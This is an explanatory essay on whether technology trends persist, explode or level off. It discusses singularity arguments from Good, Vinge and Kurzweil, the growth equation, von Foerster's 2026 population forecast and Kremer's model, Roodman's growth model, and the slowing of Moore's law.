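# Do exponential technology trends persist, explode or limit themselves?

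## Exponential, hyperbolic and self-limiting growth

Many measures of technology have risen for decades by a roughly constant percentage a year. The number of transistors on a chip is the best-known case, and the amount of computing that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a newer one. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. A quantity growing at 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, and one growing at 60% a year doubles about every 18 months.

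People who accept the same data disagree about what comes next. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expects a singularity. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he wrote that before the middle of this century technology would be growing so steeply that the curve would look vertical. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis expects a plateau. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he answered that all natural processes that grow exponentially eventually turn out to follow S-curves, which level off. Much of the disagreement is about feedback, meaning whether growth strengthens or uses up the conditions for more growth. A little algebra makes that question precise.

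### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about technical change so fast that it seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and gave no cause for the singularity.

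In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create such intelligence, and that people would then have to discard their existing models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His claim is about the limits of prediction and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change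 2005*, described a singularity as "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Kurzweil also conceded that the growth rates on his near-vertical curve stay finite. In this tradition, the technological singularity is a supposed period in which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can predict or control.

Economists have a more modest notion of a singularity. William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" for a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and AI. Such an acceleration should be visible in ordinary statistics.

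In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is the date at which a formula gives an infinite value. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on such formulas expects the real quantity to become infinite. Like physicists, he treats a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down before that point. A formula that gives an infinite value in some year must therefore be wrong by then, and it does not by itself forecast Vinge's singularity for that year.

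### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation covers most of the cases in which growth feeds on itself:

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here A is the level of something, such as computing power or population, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c scales that speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level feeds back into further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(p−1), from which the three regimes follow.

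When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. (At p = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at p = 0.5 it grows with the square of time.)

When p equals 1, the percentage rate is c at every level, so growth is exponential. The level eventually passes every finite value but never reaches infinity.

When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with the level. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. With c = 0.2 a year, p = 1.5 and a starting value of 1, the first doubling takes 2.9 years, the next 2.1, then 1.5, then 1.0, each about 71% as long as the last. An endless series that shrinks in this way has a finite sum, here ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade. In general, for a start at 1, the singularity is 1/(c·(p−1)) years away. Lowering p from 1.5 to 1.1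 moves it from ten years away to fifty, so the date depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly.

The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population had once grown at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that almost every measure of human output had accelerated over the same period. Christiano did not expect the acceleration to continue forever. He asked whether the economy could still reach growth of 10% or 100% a year before hitting limits, and thought most people would count that as a singularity. His usage is close to the economic sense of the word, while Felten was arguing against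 the mathematical sense.

The equation above misses a narrow range of growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A), whose solution is a double exponential: the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Starting at 2, A passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three. But A never becomes infinite, because its successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that series has no finite sum, unlike the one for p = 1.5. Kurzweil (2001) described the growth of computing as double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, his name for the thesis that technological progress speeds itself up, so his mathematics contains no singularity in the strict sense.

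A plain exponential has no turning point either. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", and his chart marks one on an exponential drawn over ten units of time. If the same curve is drawn over twenty units, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the bend appears much further to the right. The percentage growth is the same at every point, so the position of the bend depends only on the axes. Kurzweil's definition of the knee as the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable is more defensible than his chart. That stage can be a real event, when the growing quantity reaches the size of something people care about. His example is a lake with lily pads on less than 1% of its surface, which seven more doublings cover completely. But in that example, the size of the lake determines both when the growth becomes noticeable and when it has to stop.

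So a record of exponential growth, however long, is no evidence of a runaway. A runaway requires either p above 1 or a later change of regime, in which some event replaces the old equation with a faster one. Vinge's argument relies on a change of regime. He expected a steady trend in computer hardware to bring machines up to human level, and the change to come only then.

### Growth with a ceiling

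The standard equation for growth that limits itself is the logistic:

dA/dt = r·A·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. While A is small next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. Absolute gains are largest at the inflection point, where A is half of K, and the whole curve is shaped like a stretched S. The bracket represents how much is left of whatever growth uses up, such as food for a population, buyers for a product or easy improvements for a technology. Ord describes the limiting effect as an extra term that is present from the start, is too small to notice at first, and later dominates.

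A logistic curve falls short of its matching exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% short at 1% of the ceiling and 10% short at 10%. Modis took Kurzweil's knee to be roughly the moment when an S-curve starts to depart from the exponential, and concluded that only about a factor of ten of further growth remained. His arithmetic is sound if the departure becomes visible at about 10% of the ceiling. But his conclusion also assumes that computing follows one S-curve with one ceiling, which Kurzweil denies.

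We can estimate how soon an observer could tell these curves apart by starting each at 1, setting c and r to 0.2 a year, and giving the logistic a ceiling of 10.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | Logistic, ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite | 4.5 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 55 | – | 8.6 |
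| 30 | 16 | 403 | – | 9.8 |

The four curves range from 1.7 to 2.0 after three years and from 4 to infinity after ten. Three years of slightly noisy data could therefore fit any of them, and milder versions are even harder to tell apart. After three years, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 reaches 1.81, compared with 1.82 for the exponential. A hyperbola with p = 1.1, which goes to infinity in year 50, reaches 1.86.

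Growth with p = 0.5 has no ceiling, yet it stays within 14% of the logistic for the first twenty years (compare the outer columns). A visible slowdown is therefore evidence against p = 1 and p = 1.5, but only very weak evidence of a plateau.

If early data cannot settle the question, people rely on default assumptions, and they disagree about those too. In *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one side argued that a growth model is inadequate if it leaves out the end of growth. The other side replied that a forecaster can stop the chart at some date and claim nothing beyond it. That reply seems right for short forecasts but useless for long ones, because a singularity by definition lies at the far end of the chart.

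In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a rule of thumb that, for a trend nobody understands, the median guess for the time until it next changes shape should equal the time since it last did. The rule is a fair corrective to people who predict every year that a trend is about to bend. But Alexander offers it only for cases of ignorance, where someone distrusts the forecasters who study what drives AI progress, and any solid knowledge of the money, chips or people behind a trend should replace it.

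### Logarithmic scales

Most charts in this debate have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Hyperbolic growth still curves upward, logistic growth levels off, and growth with p below 1 gets less steep but never levels off.

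Kurzweil shows the effect of scale by plotting the number of computers connected to the Internet on both an ordinary and a logarithmic chart. On the ordinary chart, nothing seems to happen until the mid-1990s, when the line shoots up. The logarithmic chart shows that growth had already been regular for years, so a reader could have projected it forward.

The same property makes forecast errors look small on a logarithmic chart. If the axis spans ten orders of magnitude, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by only 3% of the chart's height, yet that error could mean a company has to pay for twice as many chips as it planned.

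### S-curves on top of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that progress across successive technologies is exponential. In his account, when one method of computing nears its limit, another takes over, and the rising parts of their S-curves join into one long climb. Vinge drew hardware progress the same way, as a line lying atop the curves of individual technologies.

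Successive technologies that each level off can together produce exponential growth, but only if they arrive regularly and their ceilings keep multiplying. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years with ten times the ceiling of the one before. The total then rises about tenfold a decade, or 26% a year. To sustain that rate, each new technology has to add more than all the earlier ones combined, and it has to arrive on time. If the technologies arrived just as regularly but all had the same ceiling, the total would grow by equal amounts, roughly in a straight line.

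Kurzweil expects this because each generation of tools helps to build the next, as computer-aided design does for computers. He thinks growth will reach the physical limits of matter and energy after this century, but within a couple of centuries. Vinge, though confident, described how the sequence could fail. Engineers might prove unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware would then plateau at a very high level. He thought this might happen in the early 2000s. That date has passed, but his objection still applies to every argument from feedback, because tools may improve more slowly than the problems they have to solve get harder.

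Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, turned the idea of successive S-curves into a forecast of a plateau. They fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, then compared the result with counts of AI papers and other series. Their fit puts the fastest growth of the present wave around 2024 and its decline around 2035 to 2040, provided that no fundamental innovation comes along. The trouble is that any finite sum of logistic curves must flatten, whatever data go into it, because each of its members does. The fit can date the plateau but cannot test whether there will be one. And the proviso about innovation bears most of the weight, since a new S-curve leaves no trace in the data before it begins. (A fit that assumes p above 1 has the mirror-image fault: it will always find a date for infinity.)

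### Inputs, outputs and effects

Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, which are signs of activity. Activity can level off while the systems keep improving, or grow rapidly while they stop improving, so it matters a good deal what a trend measures. Some trends track inputs, such as money, researchers or computing power. Others track outputs, meaning how well the resulting technology performs. Still others track effects on the wider world, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP) or gains in health.

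Exponential inputs need not give exponential outputs. In a second CITP post, Felten plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards on the Elo scale, the usual rating of chess skill. Over those thirty-odd years, computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line. Vinge had imagined a general law of this kind as one way for the singularity not to happen. Under that law, the best possible effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so exponential growth in hardware would give only linear growth in effectiveness.

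Felten's example is less damaging than it looks, however, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether Elo or the odds are the natural unit, and neither answer is obviously wrong. Most measures of AI ability have the same ambiguity. Ord encounters it in models of AI research, where A often stands for how efficiently an AI system uses computing power. If A explodes in such a model, the result is an enormous supply of cheap machine labour, but how much more intelligent any one machine has become remains an open question.

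Exponential improvement in a technology need not produce exponential growth in its effects. Felten compared the improvement of human health to the slow growth of a savings account, and contrasted it with the pace of computer chips. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, all the progress would result in a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis partly reflects this difference between a technology and its effects. Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed of computers per dollar, while part of Modis's is that US GDP no longer grows exponentially. These observations could both be correct, since computing can keep doubling while the economy grows no faster than before.

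## World population and the forecast of infinity for November 2026

The best-known forecast of hyperbolic growth was about people rather than machines. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. The formula matched nearly two thousand years of estimates and reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, and UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that the forecast had failed.

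Still, the forecast was more accurate than those of professional demographers for about thirty years. An economist later described a mechanism that could explain why population growth had fitted a hyperbola. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth rely on a version of that mechanism.

### A formula that worked for thirty years

A literature search gave von Foerster, Mora and Amiot 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped any estimate that they suspected of merely repeating another, so that no single guess would count twice. A least-squares fit then gave them

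N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bracket is the time left until infinity. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the growth equation of the previous section, this is a p of about 2. The typical estimate lay within about 7% of the curve.

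The fit had an error of five and a half years either way, and the exact day was a joke. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. But von Foerster and his two colleagues defended the method seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the same equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Measured in years, their own extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last data point, but the population on their curve doubled almost five times between the year 1 and 1958 and then had to double infinitely often by 2026.

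Putting mid-year dates into the formula gives the following comparison with United Nations (UN) figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

So the doomsday formula underestimated the population in 1975. In a 1962 passage quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the demographer Harold Dorn expected the formula to fail faster than any earlier forecast, but it did not. According to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose 2026 essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), hyperbolic growth consistently outperformed the conventional projections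 of the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low.

Demographers also objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the objection was little use for estimating when the formula would fail, because a trend may end long before it reaches such a limit. The formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, when it predicts a population of about 120 billion.

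### How more people could mean faster growth

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team proposed that people differ because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population is better at protecting itself from nature. The team only sketched this explanation, and tested the resulting curve rather than the proposed cause. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) built a more exact model, a loop with three links.

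More people produce more ideas. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough, so the benefit of each invention does not shrink as the population grows. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population, P:

(dA/dt)/A = g·P

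Ideas raise output by improving technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is Y = A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α lies between 0 and 1. Output rises in proportion to technology, but doubling the number of workers less than doubles output.

Kremer followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that more output supports more people. When income per person is above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level. Income per person, Y/P, therefore stays fixed, so P must rise in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one half, a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to about 2% more people, each no richer than before.

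Putting the links together gives

(dP/dt)/P = g·P/(1−α)

so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. That is a hyperbola with p = 2, almost exactly the one that von Foerster's team had found by curve fitting. Neither link between people and technology would do this alone. A fixed rate of invention would make population grow exponentially, and without the Malthusian link more inventions would make people richer instead of more numerous.

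Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the size of the population for most of that time. This is fairly weak evidence, because many other things also rose over history and any of them might have caused the faster growth.

Kremer's geographical evidence is more interesting. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another, and people in all of them lived by hunting and gathering. If larger populations invent faster, the largest region should have been furthest ahead when European ships reconnected them around 1500, and it was. By Kremer's figures, the Old World then had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians,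 and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out long before. But these are only five cases, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, which would have favoured it whatever its population.

### The link that broke

Ideas still raise output. What has stopped is the conversion of output into people.

Demographers call the change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and population grows very fast because birth rates are still high. Birth rates fall later because more children survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, women have better-paid alternatives to a large family, and contraception becomes available. Richer populations then generally have fewer children than poorer ones, the reverse of what Malthus assumed. Rising output now raises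 income per person instead of population, so the number of potential inventors no longer grows with output.

The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, puts the figure at four in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now. The population is still growing because large generations have reached childbearing age and people live longer. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using the UN's 2024 projections, gives 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026 and a growth rate of 0.83% for the year. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

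Von Foerster's team calculated that holding the population steady would require a birth rate about half that of 1960, or just above two children per family. They thought this would need a deliberate control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Some governments used coercion, China's above all, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children.

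Kremer's fuller model includes this reversal. Population growth rises with income while people are poor, then falls as income rises further, so the model itself produces the end of hyperbolic growth. This is an advantage over a fitted hyperbola, which has no mechanism to end the growth. But Kremer was writing some thirty years after growth had peaked, so he was explaining the reversal rather than predicting it.

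### How early the change was visible

UN estimates put the peak population growth rate at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025). David Roodman, an economist writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put it at 2.1% in 1968. In 1963 China was recovering from the famine of 1959–61, and the rebound probably inflated that year's rate, so the two dates conflict less than they seem to.

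The peak in population growth seemed at the time to support the formula. The formula's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, or about 1.6% for 1963, well below the actual rate. Population was growing faster than the formula predicted because death rates in poor countries had fallen and birth rates had not yet followed. That fall in death rates was the first stage of the process that ended hyperbolic growth.

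By the late 1970s, population growth had fallen below the rate the formula required. That rate was 2.0% a year and rising, while actual growth was about 1.8% and had been falling for a decade. Fertility had dropped by about one child per woman. A careful observer could have rejected the formula by about 1980, though perhaps not with complete confidence, because China, with a fifth of the world's population, held no census between 1964 and 1982.

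Those who compared population totals took longer to notice the departure from the formula. When the systems scientist Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, the total was about 7% ahead, down from 12% in 1975. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates when the total fell behind to around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had it ahead in 1994. Because a total includes all the growth of earlier decades, it kept agreeing with the formula for about fifteen years after the growth rate had stopped.

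### How good the ancient numbers are

Modern scholars have inferred most of the early totals in the two thousand years of data, because people in antiquity took only a few censuses, such as those of Han China. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1. The atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), which Kremer drew on, gives 170 million, and other estimates go up to 300 million.

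In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) objected that many of the atlas's figures are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy. That inference is a particular problem for Kremer, because any link the figures show between population and technology may reflect the compilers' own assumption.

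The model fits recent centuries much better. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that it agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the 20th century. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, with a doubling time of roughly 2,000 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

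World population growth clearly accelerated, with the doubling time falling from 2,000 years to little more than 30 by the 1960s. But the data do not establish that growth followed a single hyperbolic law throughout. The early numbers are too poor to clearly distinguish such a law from a long period of slow exponential growth followed by one great acceleration during the centuries of global trade, industry and modern medicine. If the hyperbola describes only the last few centuries, the evidence for it comes from a single episode, which is now over.

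### The same method applied to world output

Economic output kept growing after births slowed, so some researchers looked for the singularity in output. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted hyperbolic curves to population, estimates of world GDP and stock-market indices, and arrived at a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, and took the slowdown as a sign that the world had begun the transition to a new regime.

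That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both acceleration and slowdown then count as evidence for it. The predicted date had also moved 25 years later in the four decades since von Foerster's forecast. Yakovenko, who fits the hyperbola to the period after 1700, gets 2030. More usefully, Johansen and Sornette showed theoretically that population, capital and technology can accelerate towards a singularity when each feeds the others, even if none would do so alone.

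Johansen and Sornette used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world GDP, which go back a million years. For most of that span, DeLong based his estimates on population, reasoning that consumption per person had long been roughly constant. This weakens the output data, because before about 1800 a curve fitted to them largely repeats the population curve.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gave the method a firmer statistical basis. Earlier forecasts fitted one smooth curve and gave one date. Roodman's model adds random shocks with lasting effects to a feedback equation for output. A lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, while a plague or a war sets growth back. Fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BC, the model gives a distribution of possible futures. Starting from the output of 2019, nearly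 all of them explode, and the median year is 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* (Davidson) restates this result as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by 30% a year or more by 2043. Standard extrapolations give about 3% or less.

The model fits recent decades badly. Output growth has been stable, while the feedback equation implies that growth should be accelerating in an economy of this size. Roodman suggested that a model with several variables might reproduce such developments better. Over the long run, the fit looks impressive, even a little too close. In a later version of the paper, Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted distributions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would fall in that range. Either the model's shocks are too large,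 or the historical series is smoother than actual history, as one would expect given that scholars partly filled it in by interpolation.

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast, and he calls the inevitability of an explosion implausible. If the model includes natural resources that growth can use up, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date, and it is less vulnerable to the criticism of the ancient data.

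### Whether machines could close the loop again

One interpretation of this history is that the feedback loop has ended permanently. Rich societies do not turn their output into more people, and the world's population will probably begin to shrink this century. Countries have kept the number of researchers growing by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot grow forever. Output has grown steadily since the 1960s, without the acceleration that a hyperbola requires, as one would expect if the feedback had stopped.

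In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) accepts most of this. He argues that the old process of turning growth into people, and people into researchers, failed around 1960, but he thinks AI might revive it by turning money into researchers directly. Output would pay for machines that do research, their ideas would raise output, and the larger output would pay for more machines. A company can add computers in months, as long as it has the money and electricity, whereas a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and parents decide whether to have one. Roodman, quoted in Vox, also names AI as the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

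The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a stock of machine researchers that grows with investment would replace the link that broke. Whether the new loop would explode or fizzle depends partly on how fast ideas become harder to find, which cannot be determined from the population record. The record also cannot be used to date an explosion. Roodman's 2047 comes from an equation fitted mostly to centuries in which growth worked through births, and a loop that worked through investment would have a different speed and exponent. The mechanism behind 2047 no longer exists unless machines can do research, and even then any explosion might come well before or after that year.

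The old loop failed because growth made people richer, and richer people made different choices about what to do with their income. The human population did not run out of food or land in the 1960s, as many people at the time feared it would. An investment loop would also depend on choices, since people would have to keep deciding to spend the extra output on more machine researchers.

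## Moore's law and the claim that all technology accelerates

The chip industry already runs on the kind of loop that Alexander hopes AI will restart. Companies sell chips, spend part of the revenue on research and then sell better chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the result in 1965. The number of components that a manufacturer could put on a chip at the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Moore's law now usually means that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles every two years.

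The count has kept to that schedule for more than half a century. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's B200, an AI processor from 2024, has 208 billion. That makes 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

Popular versions of Moore's law describe faster growth than a doubling every two years. Felten's CITP post states the law as a doubling of computers' speed and capacity every 18 months, which would be a ten-billion-fold gain over fifty years. A two-year doubling would give only about a 34-million-fold gain. In 2001, Kurzweil argued that computing power quadruples every two years, because circuits packed twice as densely also run twice as fast when electrons have less far to travel. This was a reasonable rule of thumb at the time, but it stopped holding within four years.

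### How heat stopped clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's 1971 chip ran at 740,000 steps per second, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in late 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the company's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 billion, when the old pace would have taken it past 600 billion.

The obstacle was heat. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

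C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how engineers could shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Suppose they reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, which halves the transistor's area. C and V each fall by 1.4 and f can rise by 1.4, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

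But voltage could not keep falling. At around one volt, transistors were hard to switch off completely, and current leaked through them even when idle. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged while the number of transistors doubles, so every square millimetre gives off twice as much heat. In October 2004, Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead of speeding up a single one. The extra processors help only with work that programmers can split into parallel parts, such as graphics and neural networks, and a lot of ordinary software is hard to split this way.

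### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Growth in density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, slowed about ten years after growth in clock speed did. Intel admitted in 2015 that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years, and its next generation of chips arrived about three years late. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, three years after the previous one. The name no longer corresponds to any dimension of the transistor. TSMC advertised a density gain of at least 15% for a typical design, whereas doubling every two years would have required a gain of about 180% over those three years.

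Manufacturers have made up the difference by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200 joins two pieces, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, and so does its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia presented in January 2026 with 336 billion transistors. The number of transistors per product has therefore quadrupled in four years, as Moore's law requires. However, the area of silicon has at least doubled, so density has only about doubled, which is well behind schedule. Density matters more to customers, since extra silicon costs more and uses more electricity.

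### What the doubling cost

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much research it took to keep the doubling going. They divided the chip industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By this measure, a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

They treat growth as a product:

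growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. If effort in 1971 is set to 1, productivity that year was 35. By 2014, effort had risen to 18 and growth was still 35%, so productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, to about 1.9. Over those 43 years, effort grew by an average of 6.7% a year and productivity halved about every ten years.

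This may mean that the exponential trend is robust. When the problems got harder, companies hired more people, and the trend continued through decades of predictions that it was about to end. Alternatively, the exponential improvement in chips may be largely the result of exponential growth in research budgets, and will last only as long as they keep growing.

A rough calculation suggests that transistor counts kept growing exponentially because research effort rose. If productivity fell because chips had already become so dense, the growth equation from the first section has a p of 1 − 6.7/34.7, or about 0.81, which means that growth would be slower than exponential with constant effort. (If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, p is closer to 1.) Had effort stayed at its 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have held about 1,100 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of three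 million times as many, and each further doubling would have taken about eight years or more. Research effort cannot outgrow the economy forever, but chip research is such a small part of the economy that this particular limit could be decades away.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research output in doublings. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so today's researchers are raising it from 32 million to 64 million times its original level, and it's hardly surprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. Measured by transistors added, output per researcher has risen nearly two-million-fold. This is a good objection to the word "harder", since whether progress has become harder depends on the unit, as it did with chess ratings. It doesn't affect a forecast, because a company that wants the next doubling still has to pay for all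 the researchers.

What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports the same rise in effort across many fields, and Bloom and colleagues found it everywhere they looked. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025) disputes the broader conclusion that productivity growth slowed fifty years ago because good ideas were running out. Some evidence for its view comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), who followed the patents of American firms for 46 years in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They found that each researcher was producing more patents, while growth unrelated to patenting had declined, which would point to causes other than research. But a patent is a legal unit, and one from today need not contain as much of an idea as one from 1980. Asterisk's argument is also much weaker for Moore's law than for the economy, because engineers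 can count transistors directly.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks Moore's law is one instance of his law of accelerating returns, which he applies to biological evolution as well as to technology. He plotted the calculations per second per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the tabulators of the 1890 US census. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by about 2000. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the fifth to reach its limits by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to replace it.

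He also gave a small model of why this happens. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. V is proportional to W, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. Each therefore feeds the other, and both grow exponentially. To make growth faster than that, Kurzweil adds N, the money people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

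(dV/dt)/V = k·N

The percentage growth rate of V now rises in step with N, which gives a double exponential. All of the acceleration comes from growth in spending, so if spending is flat, the model gives an ordinary exponential. The model also leaves out any tendency for problems to get harder, so more resources always mean faster growth. But in the chip industry, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same.

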